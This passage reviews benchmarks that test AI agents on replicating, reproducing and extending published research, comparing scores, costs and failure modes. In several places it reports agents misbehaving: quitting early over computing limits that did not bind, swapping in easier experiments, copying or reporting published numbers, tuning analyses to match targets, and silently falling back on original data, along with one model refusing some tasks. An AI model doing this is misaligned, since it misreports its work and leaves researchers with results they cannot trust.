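This comparison favours the people, because they had more time and their figure is the best of three attempts, whereas o1's scores are averages. o1 made most of its progress in the first hour and was ahead in the early hours. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and overtook o1 after about a day.

Even the best human attempts matched only 8.9% of the results, so a low score on result items does not by itself mean that an agent lacks a skill that researchers have. Two days and one graphics processor may be too little for these papers. A score of 100% is also unrealistic. Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original authors' code to get full marks, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

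### Code that nobody runs

Starace and colleagues estimate that in a full PaperBench evaluation, running o1 for 12 hours on each paper cost about $400 per paper in 2025, or $8,000 for all 20, plus $66 per paper for grading. They therefore released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the judge grades only the code items and nobody runs the program. It needs no GPU and costs about $10 per paper to grade.

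On Code-Dev, o1 scored 43.4%, against 24.4% on the full test with the same scaffold. This difference is expected, because Code-Dev leaves out the items on which o1 scored almost nothing. More surprisingly, o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so a Code-Dev score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in full scores. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy first indication.

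Many later developers have still reported Code-Dev scores, and some have compared them with scores from the full test. According to its developers, *ReproAgent* (2026), a system for turning papers into code, scored 73.7% over all 20 papers with Claude Sonnet 4.5, just ahead of a rival system, DeepCode, at 73.5%. They also report a gain of almost 54 points over BasicAgent, but their BasicAgent figures are Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the full test, which includes execution and results. That agent scored 35.4% when graded on code items alone, so the gain on comparable items is closer to 38 points, and some of that must come from the newer model.

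*DeepCode* (2025) claims to have beaten human experts, reporting a score of 75.9%, give or take 4.5 points, on the papers that the PhDs attempted, against 72.4% for the PhDs. The lead is smaller than the stated margin of error. The 72.4% is also the human score on code items only. The same people scored 41.4% overall, and they had to spend part of their 48 hours getting experiments to run, which Code-Dev does not require. The comparison supports the narrower claim that by late 2025 a specialised agent could write code for these papers that an LLM judge rated about as highly as the experts' code.

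Published Code-Dev averages alone aren't enough to rank these systems, because the choice of papers and attempts can change a score as much as a better agent would. DeepCode averaged 84.8% on a set of five papers, 11 points above its average for all 20. The best score in *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), 60.3%, also covers five papers and uses only the best of three runs for each.

### Newer scores on the full test

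*AgentTime* (October 2026) reports scores for much newer models on the full PaperBench test, including execution. The study uses PaperBench as one of several benchmarks to examine whether agents can estimate and control their own running time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 40.1%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 35.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.8%.

These scores are well above those of early 2025, but they rest on very few attempts. Each model had nine runs, and the averages appear to include only four for Astra, seven for Fable and all nine for Sol. No average can therefore cover all 20 papers, and Astra may have the highest because its four runs were on easier ones. The instructions also told agents that their script could run for up to seven days on an A10, but the researchers stopped each script after four hours on an H100, a faster processor. An agent that planned a long experiment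 based on the instructions may have lost credit.

Astra scored 40.1% and the PhDs scored 41.4%, but on different sets of papers, and the human figure is the best of three attempts, so the scores don't show that agents have caught up. Without the breakdown by kind of item, it is also unclear whether Astra gained its extra points by writing better code or by recovering more results.

| System | Source of the score | Version | Basis | Score |
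|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Starace and colleagues | full | 20 papers, average of three runs | 21.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | *AgentTime* | full | apparently four runs | 40.1 |
| ReproAgent | *ReproAgent* | Code-Dev | 20 papers | 73.7 |
| DeepCode | *DeepCode* | Code-Dev | papers with a human baseline | 75.9 |
| PaperCoder with added code library | *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* | Code-Dev | five papers, best of three runs | 60.3 |

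### Grading only the answers

An examiner can avoid giving too much partial credit by grading only the results, not the code. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this for 20 astrophysics papers, which were divided into 111 tasks, mostly with the help of the papers' authors. Each task asks for one or more numbers, and the agent gets credit only if all of them fall within a tolerance set by the author.

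The tasks vary widely in size. An expert could do one of the easiest, counting the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, in a few minutes. For one of the hardest, which would take an expert several weeks, the agent has to write its own version of Abacus, a program that simulates how huge numbers of particles attract one another, and measure the error in the forces it computes.

Ye and colleagues removed the figures from the papers and masked the numbers that would reveal an answer. When they left the numbers in, some agents' scores rose by 15 to 20% or more because the agents copied the numbers, often after several failed attempts at the computation. To see whether the models already knew the answers, they also took away the tools for running code and made the models guess. The models guessed fewer than 9% correctly.

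The best model on ReplicationBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22%, almost the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21% on PaperBench. The achievements are very different, because all of the 22% is for correct results, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched hardly any. The ReplicationBench tasks are also smaller on average and come with detailed instructions. The instructions for the Abacus task, for example, set out the force calculation step by step, including the formula to use at short distances. The tasks test whether an agent can implement a method faithfully more than whether it can work the method out from the paper.

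Because the agents had this much guidance, their failures are informative. Ye and colleagues, along with other experts, read the agents' work and found that agents often gave up early, citing computing limits that did not actually stop them. The median run of OpenAI's o4-mini lasted two minutes out of an allowed six hours. Agents also replaced the specified method with a simpler one, or left out a step that an astronomer would have known to include. These errors were often invisible to anyone outside the field. In other cases, the plan was sound but the program ran out of time or memory.

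Reliability was also a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22%, but would have scored 39% if only the best of its several attempts at each paper had counted. It could do many of the tasks some of the time, which is of limited use to a researcher who does not know the right answer and so cannot tell which attempt to believe.

### Partial credit and full recovery

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for some of the newest models. It has 93 tasks, each built around one claim from a published paper, in 12 areas including antennas, photonic devices, computational chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. The agent gets the paper, a description of what it must deliver and a machine with the scientific software it needs. The median time limit is seven hours. As in PaperBench, the agent submits a program, and the examiners rerun it on a clean machine and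 grade only the output.

Wu and colleagues divide the rubric items into three stages. *Modelling* covers whether the agent set up the right physical or biological system, *execution* covers whether the computation ran properly, and *validation* covers whether the processed results support the paper's claim. A task's score is again a weighted average, but Wu and colleagues also count the tasks that score above 90%, which they treat as fully reproduced (in the terms used here, fully replicated).

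These two measures can differ widely. An average of 59% could mean that an agent completes 59% of the tasks perfectly and fails the rest outright, or gets about 59% of the way through every task. The first agent would be useful straight away because it would finish more than half of its tasks, while the second would finish none.

Real agents are much closer to the second. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59.08%, but passed the 90% mark on only 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%). Fable 5.1 averaged 58.17% and passed the mark on 12.90% of tasks, although Opus 5, another Anthropic model, handled the roughly 12% of tasks that Fable refused. Across all ten combinations of model and scaffold, the average score was 49.26% and the average rate of full replication was 8.60%. On 71 of the tasks, none of the ten reached 90%.

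An expert completed each of those 71 tasks before it entered the benchmark, so all of them can be done. But Wu and colleagues did not have people attempt the tasks under the agents' conditions, so it is unknown how many a specialist would finish in seven hours.

Validation was the weakest stage, with an average of 42.91%, against 62.73% for modelling and 61.83% for execution. In 304 attempts the agent scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but only 53 of these passed 90% overall. One reason is that PaperBenchX appears to give validation more than half of the total weight, judging by the published averages. PaperBench gives more than half to code, so a 59% on PaperBenchX represents more recovered findings than a 59% on PaperBench.

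An agent can complete its simulations and still get the wrong answer. In one task, the agent had to simulate a component that guides light into a chip and should work about equally well for light of either polarisation. Astra ran all the simulations and got full marks for execution, but in one of them the coupling for one polarisation was only 0.0474, and Astra's validation score was 41.9%. In another task, on a smartphone with eight antennas, Astra recorded a critical length as a reference value but didn't use it in the model, so the simulation software ran normally and produced plausible output for the wrong antenna.

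Wu and colleagues conclude that agents can build and run scientific workflows but struggle to validate them. The scores don't quite establish this, because a mistake in the model will usually show up as a wrong number at the validation stage. The antenna's missing length, for example, was a modelling error, regardless of the stage at which the agent lost marks for it. But the agents could compare their results with the values published in the paper. Either they did not notice the mismatch, or they noticed it and could not find the cause before handing in their work. Both failures matter in research, but they need different remedies.

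Across the ten combinations, the number of turns was barely related to the result. Fable 5.1 averaged 113 turns per task and Astra averaged 349, but their scores were nearly the same. Performance varied much more by field, from an average of 34% on radio-frequency filters to 84% in computational materials science, though the latter figure is based on only four tasks.

The 90% mark is itself a little lenient, because an agent can pass it while failing completely on something that carries a small weight. *PRBench* (2026), a test on physics papers, avoids this problem by requiring a score above 0.9 on each of four dimensions. Understanding the method carries a weight of only 0.05 in the overall average, so an agent could score zero on it and still average 0.95, but it would not count as having replicated the paper. Under this stricter rule, none of the agents tested had replicated a physics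 paper from start to finish, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a September review of progress.

### What the agent adds, and what it is spared

Rebuilding a method requires more understanding than rerunning it. An agent cannot write SharpZO's Z-pruning without working out what the formula means, and a PaperBench-style rubric would check that part of the program directly. Partial scores are useful because an agent that gets high marks for code has shown, barring mistakes by the judge, that it can turn a technical description into a program a reader would accept.

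The agent must also supply what the paper leaves out, and experiments in *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* suggest that this is a real obstacle. The researchers gave agents a library of working code from papers related to the target, excluding the target's own repository. The library raised the average Code-Dev score of PaperCoder, an existing system for writing code from papers, from 42.3% to 53.2% with one model and from 52.2% to 60.3% with another. Removing the code from the library hurt performance more than removing the paper summaries or the technique descriptions. The agents often seemed to understand roughly what a method did but lack the practical details of how people implement it. But the benefit varied. With a simpler scaffold, the library added 24 points on one paper and nothing on another.

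Outside machine learning, the details a paper leaves out are often scientific decisions. An agent simulating an optical device has to choose the boundary conditions and decide whether the calculation has converged. A poor choice may produce no error message, so the agent needs some knowledge of the field to notice the mistake.

Replication also tests planning. Rerunning a paper's code is mostly a sequence of small repairs, and the existing program shows how the parts fit together. In a replication, the agent has to decide what to build first, which experiments it has the resources to run, and when to stop writing code and start running it. Planning was an obvious weakness in 2025. Extending o1's time on PaperBench from 12 to 36 hours raised its score by less than two points. Newer scores suggest improvement, but they do not separate planning from the other skills.

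The paper still supplies the question, the design and the expected answer. Its authors have already found that the experiment works, so a replicating agent doesn't have to judge whether the idea is good. PaperBenchX also specifies the conditions to simulate and the evidence to deliver, and ReplicationBench specifies the quantity to compute.

The published results are perhaps the greatest help to an agent rebuilding a method. In PaperBench and PaperBenchX, the agent can read them and use them to debug, though it cannot earn credit by copying them. If the paper reports 79% and the agent's program gets 52%, something is probably wrong with the program, and the agent knows to keep looking. A researcher who gets 52% with a new method has to work out whether the program has a bug or the method is bad.

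## How much does performance fall when the code is withheld?

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on CORE-Bench v1.1, while GPT-6 Astra scored 40.1% on PaperBench, which withholds the code. The gap of about 60 points can't be attributed to the missing code alone, because the scores come from different models working on different papers. PaperBench also gives partial credit, which CORE-Bench does not, and its experiments can take much longer to run.

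Differences like these can matter as much as the code does. In RECLAIM, the best agent succeeded on only 41% of the papers with released code, data and trained weights, far below the usual scores on CORE-Bench v1.1. To measure the effect of missing code, researchers have to give the same agents more code for some tasks than for others and grade every attempt the same way.

### A hundred papers sorted by what their authors released

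Salunkhe and colleagues built RECLAIM from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. They sampled 1,000 papers and had an AI agent check which artifacts anyone could download. Of the 687 papers the agent fully verified, 33% came with code, data and weights, 44% lacked only the weights, and 13% had no code. The rest either lacked something essential or reported no experiments. Salunkhe and colleagues then chose 100 papers, checked them by hand and divided them almost equally among three tiers.

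| Tier | Papers | What the authors released | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 34 | Code, data and weights | Run the experiment |
| Retrain | 33 | Code and data | Train the model, then run the experiment |
| Reimplement | 33 | No code, but the datasets are public | Write the method, then do everything else |

In the terms used here, the Run and Retrain tiers test reproduction and the Reimplement tier tests replication.

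Salunkhe and colleagues fixed one target result for each paper before any agent started. They chose the least resource-intensive experiment that still supports the paper's central claim. For 62 papers the target is a single number, such as SharpZO's 79.42%. Most of the others have less exact targets. In 21 papers the method has to beat a stated baseline, and in 14 it has to clear a threshold.

The agent gets the paper, links to whatever the authors released, and up to 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100 GPU, depending on how much computing the experiment is expected to need. It has to install all the software itself, on a cluster whose processors some Python packages do not support, and decide how to use the GPU time.

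Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models in the same simple scaffold, with one attempt per paper. An LLM judge graded the logs and outputs of each attempt from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counted as a success.

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 4 of 33 (12%) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 9 of 34 (26%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 5 of 33 (15%) |
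| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 of 34 (15%) | 6 of 33 (18%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 34 (9%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |

The best rates in the three tiers are 41%, 27% and 15%, but no single agent achieved all three. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, fell further, from 41% to 12%.

With so few papers, a gap of that size could be luck. A two-proportion test compares it with the gap that chance alone would tend to produce. If the tiers were equally hard, the best estimate of the agent's success rate would be the combined one, *p* = (14 + 4) / (34 + 33) = 0.269. The standard error of the difference between the tiers would then be

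√[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/34 + 1/33)] = 0.108

The observed difference is 0.412 − 0.121 = 0.291, which is 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, less than once in a hundred such comparisons. The test shows that there is a gap, but its size could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 49 points.

The same calculation for the other three agents gives *z* between 0.4 and 1.2, so none of their declines is convincing alone. Pooling all four agents would give a larger *z*, but it would be misleading because they attempted the same papers, so one unusually hard paper would count four times.

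Missing weights seem to matter less than missing code. All four agents did worst in the Reimplement tier, but only DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a lower success rate on Retrain papers than on Run papers. That difference (*z* = 1.2) could easily be due to chance.

### How attempts fail with and without code

A language model also assigned each attempt one main outcome based on its record. The table combines the two tiers that have released code.

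| Main outcome | Run and Retrain (268 attempts) | Reimplement (132 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered the target | 59 (22%) | 13 (10%) |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the target | 61 (23%) | 15 (11%) |
| Rebuilt some or all of the method without checking it | 25 (9%) | 38 (29%) |
| Ran a different experiment | 22 (8%) | 24 (18%) |
| Measured the wrong model, dataset or data split | 27 (10%) | 11 (8%) |
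| Never started the experiment | 3 (1%) | 10 (8%) |
| Reported a number found in the authors' files | 9 (3%) | 0 |
| Installation failure, no result or no label | 62 (23%) | 21 (16%) |

The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write some or all of the method and never check any part of it against the paper's numbers. In one case, MiniMax-M2.7 was rebuilding a method for classifying images when some categories have far fewer examples than others. The paper reports 61.4% accuracy for ordinary training, its baseline. The agent's version reached only 54.2%, so something was probably already wrong with its data or training. The agent built the new method on top of it anyway and reached 40.8% against a target of 65.9%.

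Agents that successfully rebuilt part of a method tended to check that part against a figure in the paper before using GPU time on it. Stronger agents seem to do this more reliably. The two weaker agents skipped this check 43 times in total, and the two stronger ones 20 times.

Agents also replaced the specified experiment with an easier one. One paper compares several methods for tracing which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour, and the target was about one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose a different method before writing any code, partly because it was "the cleanest to implement".

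Another error, measuring the wrong artifact, was no rarer among the stronger agents. The two stronger agents made it 21 times and the two weaker ones 17 times. The mistake is easy to make because authors keep updating their repositories after publication. For example, the current code for TabDPT, a model for tabular data, loads a newer version than the one in the paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the mismatch, installed an older release and came within 0.002 of the published values. For seven of the papers, the released documentation or configuration gives a setting that contradicts the paper.

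Released code can also fail to do what the paper describes, so an agent with working code may still need to read the paper. The training script for TAMI, a method for predicting links in networks that change over time, accepts a setting called gamma but never passes it on, so it trains with 0.5 instead of the paper's 0.9 and gives no error. Muse Spark 1.2 found and fixed the omission, and its five runs averaged 98.90 against a published 98.89.

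One of the successes shows that an agent can match a paper's score without reproducing most of the method's advantage. In the code for LayerNorm Scaling, a change to the normalisation layers of language models, a mismatch between capital and small letters left the method switched off. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the fault by comparing the code with a copy in the paper's supplement. With the method working, its model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 24.93, against 25.76 in the paper. But the agent's baseline model, without the method, reached 25.07, which is also within 5% of the paper's figure. The method's advantage was 0.14, compared with 0.97 in the paper, though the agent's result came from only one run of each model.

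Most agents stopped long before they ran out of computing time. Failed attempts used 29% of their GPU budget on average, and all attempts together used 1,888 of the 10,208 hours available. In the group with the largest budgets, agents used 6% of their hours and succeeded once in 48 attempts. A bigger budget would therefore probably not have helped much. It's less clear whether the agents could have succeeded by using their remaining hours, since more computing time doesn't help an agent that has misunderstood the method and is running the wrong program. But in the 13 attempts where the agent never started the experiment, it had typically worked out that the experiment would fit the budget and then stopped anyway.

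### What else differs between the tiers

Each tier in RECLAIM contains different papers, so the lower scores may have causes other than missing code. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that experiments in the Reimplement tier need 19 H100-hours on average, compared with about 12 in the Retrain tier and 4 in the Run tier. Eight Reimplement papers need more than 32 hours, while no Run paper does. All four agents scored lower on papers that needed more computing, and their overall average fell from 4.8 out of 10 in the smallest budget group to 2.5 in the largest. Some of the fall from 41% to 12% may therefore come from the size of the experiments. Authors who do not release code may also describe their methods less carefully.

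Other differences could widen or narrow the gap. Any code the models had memorised would raise their scores in the Run and Retrain tiers. The cluster's unusual processors probably lowered those scores. Five of MiniMax-M2.7's eight installation failures in the Run tier happened because packages had no prebuilt version for that hardware.

Nobody has attempted the 100 papers by hand on the same cluster, so when an agent ran the right experiment but missed the target, which happened 76 times, the cause could be an error by the agent, random variation or a mistake in the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so these success rates are a poor guide to what the best agents of late 2026 can do.

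### The same papers with and without the code

A cleaner approach is to give agents the same paper twice, once with the code and once without. The preregistered study *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* (2026) does this for 16 articles published in *Psychological Science* in 2025. The journal's checkers had already reproduced all of them, so the results were known to be reproducible.

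The researchers divided the articles into 35 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each attempted every task once with the authors' code and once without it, for a total of 140 runs. The agent received the manuscript and the data in both conditions. A target here is a group of values that the article reports together, and the agent has to get all of the required values right.

| Agent | Targets, with code | Targets, without code | Single values, with code | Single values, without code |
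|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 39.5% | 85.5% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9% | 41.3% | 83.7% | 59.7% |

Withholding the code lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 34 points and Claude's by about 29. This is better evidence than RECLAIM's that missing code lowers performance, because both conditions use the same papers. It also comes from stronger models.

Using the same articles with and without code matters because the articles vary widely in difficulty. Across both conditions, the two agents recovered an average of 87% of the targets for the easiest article and 30% for the hardest. That 57-point gap is nearly twice the effect of withholding the code. If the researchers had given code for eight articles and withheld it for the other eight, an unlucky split could have hidden or exaggerated the effect.

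The size of the gap depends on how answers are marked. In the figures above, an answer counts as correct if it rounds to the published number. Under a stricter rule, GPT-5.5's score with code falls from 73.3% to 57.4%, because the tolerance for more than half of the values is narrower than the precision to which the articles report them. The overall averages imply that the gap, averaged over both agents, would then be about 26 points instead of 31.

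The manuscript showed the published results, so an agent could have adjusted its analysis until its numbers matched them. The researchers forbade this once an agent had produced a complete set of results, and checked the records for violations. In the 90 runs they judged free of such adjustments, agents recovered 57.8% of targets, close to the 56.0% for all runs, so the adjustments probably did not inflate the scores much.

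Most analyses in psychology use standard statistical methods that existing software provides, so an agent without the code mainly has to work out which participants to exclude, how to combine questionnaire items into a variable and which terms to include in a model. The researchers have not yet published how often the agents got each kind of decision wrong, because human reviewers are still checking the classifications. Until they do, it isn't clear whether the agents failed because they misread the articles or because the articles omit necessary details.

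The 30-point effect therefore shouldn't be applied to machine learning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate in RECLAIM fell by almost the same number of points, but that was about 70% of its successes, compared with a little over 40% for the agents in psychology.

### Taking the code away piece by piece

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) measures how performance changes between full code and no code by removing parts of working programs. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, uses four machine learning papers that other researchers had already replicated. The agent gets the paper with its numerical results deleted, a machine with the right software, the command that runs the experiment, and the original code with one to five functions missing. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiments and report results within 5% of those from the complete code.

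Kim and colleagues chose 85 functions that the experiments depend on, averaging 26 lines each. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so the absolute scores are out of date, but the way the scores decline is still informative. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model passed. The last column squares the score for one function, which is the pass rate to expect for two functions if a model succeeded at each independently and at the same rate.

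| Model | One function missing | Two missing | Expected for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 35.3 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

With five functions missing, most models passed almost nothing. Most of this sudden drop is what repeated chances to fail would produce, though Kim and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the task becomes much harder as it approaches full replication. If an agent gets each function right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* right with probability *p*ⁿ. The observed scores for two functions are somewhat lower than *p*², but the difference is small for a test with 94 tasks. The limits of 50 steps, 30 minutes and $1 also stayed the same however much code the agent had to write.

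The same arithmetic applies to much better agents. An agent that wrote 95% of functions correctly would get all five right in a set of five 77% of the time, but would get all 23 functions in one of these papers right only 31% of the time. The formula is too pessimistic for agents that test their work as they go, since they can find and correct mistakes, but it helps explain why checking each part of a rebuilt method matters so much in RECLAIM.

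Agents can use the surrounding code as a substitute for the paper. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it. Kim and colleagues found that the agent could often infer the missing function from the rest of the program, and that agents tended to imitate nearby code more than they followed the text. The paper became more useful as more code was removed, and with four functions missing, GPT-4o passed no tasks without it. Filling in one function therefore mostly tests the ability to read code, even though the task looks like a small replication.

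Existing code also gives an agent immediate feedback. Agents' first attempts crashed 69% of the time, but the agents could then read the error message and try again. GPT-4o passed only 8.3% of the one-function tasks when Kim and colleagues made it follow a fixed sequence of steps with no chance to debug. An agent writing a whole program from scratch has nothing to run until it has written much of the code.

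### How people manage without the code

People also find it hard to rebuild a method from its description. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and, as Salunkhe and colleagues recount, succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. That is far above the best agent's 15% in RECLAIM's Reimplement tier, but Raff worked under very different conditions. He spread the work over several years and chose papers relevant to a software library he was building, so he knew the field and could draw on earlier attempts. He also counted a paper as a success if about three-quarters of its claims held up, whereas an agent in RECLAIM has to meet one target fixed in advance.

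Original authors who agree to help can make up for some of what a paper leaves out, but the agents in RECLAIM had nobody to ask. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Raff's success rate was 84% after he contacted the original authors.

Gundersen and colleagues directly compared papers with and without shared code. They took 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, excluded eight that needed unavailable data or special hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the others.

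| What the authors shared | Papers | Fully successful | Partly successful | Failed or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

They therefore had at least partial success with 86% of the papers that came with code and 33% of those that did not. This 53-percentage-point gap is larger than any in the agent studies, but it is based on 22 papers. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about a 6% probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if sharing code made no difference. As in RECLAIM, the comparison is also between different papers rather than the same papers with and without code.

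"Fully successful" is also a generous description, because it means only that every experiment the researchers finished agreed with the original. For one of these papers, they finished one experiment out of ten. The code was often incomplete too. In five cases the authors had shared the method but not the program that ran the experiments, so the researchers had to write that themselves. Even partial code seems to have helped greatly by settling questions that the text left open. More than half of the 22 papers described their implementation ambiguously.

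Other researchers have had much less success with shared code. Gundersen and colleagues cite three studies in which people ran the available code and could repeat only 25%, 26% and 32% of the work they selected. How much code helps evidently depends on its condition and on how much the person running it is willing to repair.

In their own attempts, poor documentation of the data reduced their success, but the quality of the code's documentation made no visible difference. They failed with all five papers where the dataset they found online did not match the one described, and with all four that did not explain how the authors had split the data for training and testing. Having the code does not necessarily solve either problem, since a program can run without errors on the wrong data.

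## What does building an extension of a paper test?

An agent that extends a study may have no published number to match. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 12 such extensions, mostly of papers about language models. The final version appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a large conference on language processing.

### Twelve experiments with hidden answers

For each paper, an expert (a PhD student or someone more senior) checked that the released code reproduced the original results, implemented the extension and recorded its results. The changes vary but are mostly small. In one task, the agent retrains a model without early stopping, the rule that ends training once performance on held-out data stops improving. In others, it runs an existing test on a different model or builds a new dataset.

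The agent gets the paper, its code and the expert's written instruction. It returns a *patch*, a file that lists the lines of code to add, remove or change. The examiners apply the patch to a fresh copy of the code, run it for up to 12 hours on the same hardware as the expert's version, and compare the results. If the expert's program gives the same result every time, the agent has to match it exactly. Otherwise, Edwards and colleagues run the expert's program five times with different random seeds and accept any result within two standard deviations of the mean.

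That range is narrow. For five runs, CORE-Bench's formula would allow about three standard deviations (2.78 × √(1 + 1/5) = 3.04), so a correct program could occasionally fall outside the narrower range used here. Edwards and colleagues make this less likely by fixing the random seeds where they can, and they found no case where the grader rejected a correct program or accepted a wrong one.

### Teaching a model a new meaning for an old word

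One of the tasks extends WinoDict, a study of whether language models can learn a word from its definition. WinoDict uses sentences in which one key word determines what a pronoun refers to, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large". The study replaces the key word with an invented one and adds a definition. If "large" becomes "dralish", defined as "of great size", a model that has learned the word can tell that "it" refers to the trophy.

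The extension uses real English words instead of invented ones. If "polite" replaces "large", the model has to ignore what "polite" usually means and use the new definition. The hypothesis is that this is harder than learning an invented word, and that the difficulty may depend on how common the borrowed word is.

The instruction specifies most of what an experimenter would otherwise have to decide. The agent must draw the replacement words from three groups: the most frequent fifth, the least frequent fifth and all words (for adjectives, the top and bottom 35%). The repository already contains the frequency lists. A past-tense verb needs a past-tense replacement, and the instruction specifies the software library that produces the right form. It also specifies the language model to test, the number of worked examples to show it (five), where to put the definition and the three files for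 the results. The agent has to find the parts of the code that build and score the sentences, change them, and write one script that runs everything.

With the best-performing scaffold, Claude 4 Sonnet passed this task in three of its five attempts and GPT-5 in two.

### Scores with and without hints

Edwards and colleagues tested six models, each in two scaffolds, with five attempts at every task. Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, did best, passing 33% of its attempts. They then repeated the tests with two levels of hints. The lower level shows the agent where to look, for example by naming the function to edit or pointing to the README for a setting. The higher level adds a list of steps taken from the expert's solution. Even with hints, no agent in this group passed more than 43% of its attempts.

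They later added Claude Opus 4.5, which did better. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed, all in OpenHands.

| Model | No hints | Where to look | Where to look and what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27 | 40 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 37 | 43 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 33 | 43 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 62 | 50 |

Without hints, Opus 4.5 passed 25 attempts (42%) and Claude 4 Sonnet passed 20 (33%), out of 60 each on only 12 tasks. The gap may be smaller, because Edwards and colleagues list a 60% pass rate for Opus 4.5 on one task but no runs that finished without an error, and these figures can't both be right. If Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at that task, its average would be 37%.

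Hints about where to look helped every model in the table, but adding a list of steps further helped only GPT-5. One task requires the agent to run an existing test on a model that also accepts images. All five of Opus 4.5's attempts crashed without hints, and all five passed with hints about where to look. When it was also given the list of steps, all five ran without an error but gave the wrong result. On another task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed every time until it was given the detailed hints, which included an instruction to use an existing helper function. It used the function incorrectly.

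Edwards and colleagues also did not let the agents run any Python code, so the agents submitted programs they had never tested. Missing files and invalid values, which a trial run would often have exposed, were among the most common causes of crashes. GPT-4o did far worse when Kim and colleagues stopped it from debugging its work, so agents that could test their patches would probably score well above the figures in the table.

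### Programs that run and give the wrong answer

About a third of Claude 4 Sonnet's unaided attempts crashed, and slightly more than a third ran to the end but gave a wrong result. The crashes are less of a problem because a researcher would notice them. Wrong results are harder to catch in an extension because the researcher has no correct number to compare them with.

In one task, GPT-5 had to measure the complexity of programs with a software library. It called the library incorrectly, and its code filled in 0.0 whenever it found no value, so the extended experiment gave exactly the same results as the original paper. In another task, both GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet made a mistake that should have stopped the program, but their error handlers fell back on the original study's version of the data. Agents also sometimes changed things they should have left alone. For example, GPT-5 changed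 the path of an output file, so the examiners' scripts could not find its results.

Edwards and colleagues examined these two agents' silent errors by hand. Mistakes in the program's logic outnumbered wrong values, such as an incorrect setting or file path, by about two to one. Most of the errors (16 of 24) would have been easy to fix once found, but even the experts who had written the solutions sometimes struggled to trace the cause.

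Better models don't necessarily make fewer of these errors. Silent failures rose from 18% of attempts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 35% with Claude 4 Sonnet, because the newer model's programs crashed much less often but only some of the additional programs that ran were correct. The share was still around 30% with Opus 4.5.

### Carrying out someone else's idea

In RExBench, unlike in a replication, an agent cannot copy the answer from the paper or debug its program by comparing the output with a published number. The agent also has to understand existing code well enough to change one part without breaking the rest. Agents failed more often when the expert's solution changed more lines of code. The number of files in the repository and the paper's citation count made no clear difference.

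Two of the tasks, COGS and Othello, are less protected against copying because their ideas come from published follow-up papers, although any public code for them is not written as a change to the original repository. Claude 4 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 passed every attempt at both. Without these two tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet's score falls from 33% to 20% and Opus 4.5's from 42% to 30%. The tasks may be easy, or the models may have learned in training how the finished experiments should look. Edwards later adapted both tasks for Harbor, a framework for running agent tests. In the original set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed five of six attempts at them, which fits either explanation.

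In all 12 tasks, the experts had done much of the research before the agent started. They had chosen the hypothesis, decided how to test it and checked that the experiment gave a stable result. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that researchers seldom get such clear instructions. An adviser is more likely to say "How about we try X this time?" and leave the student to work out what that involves by trial and error.

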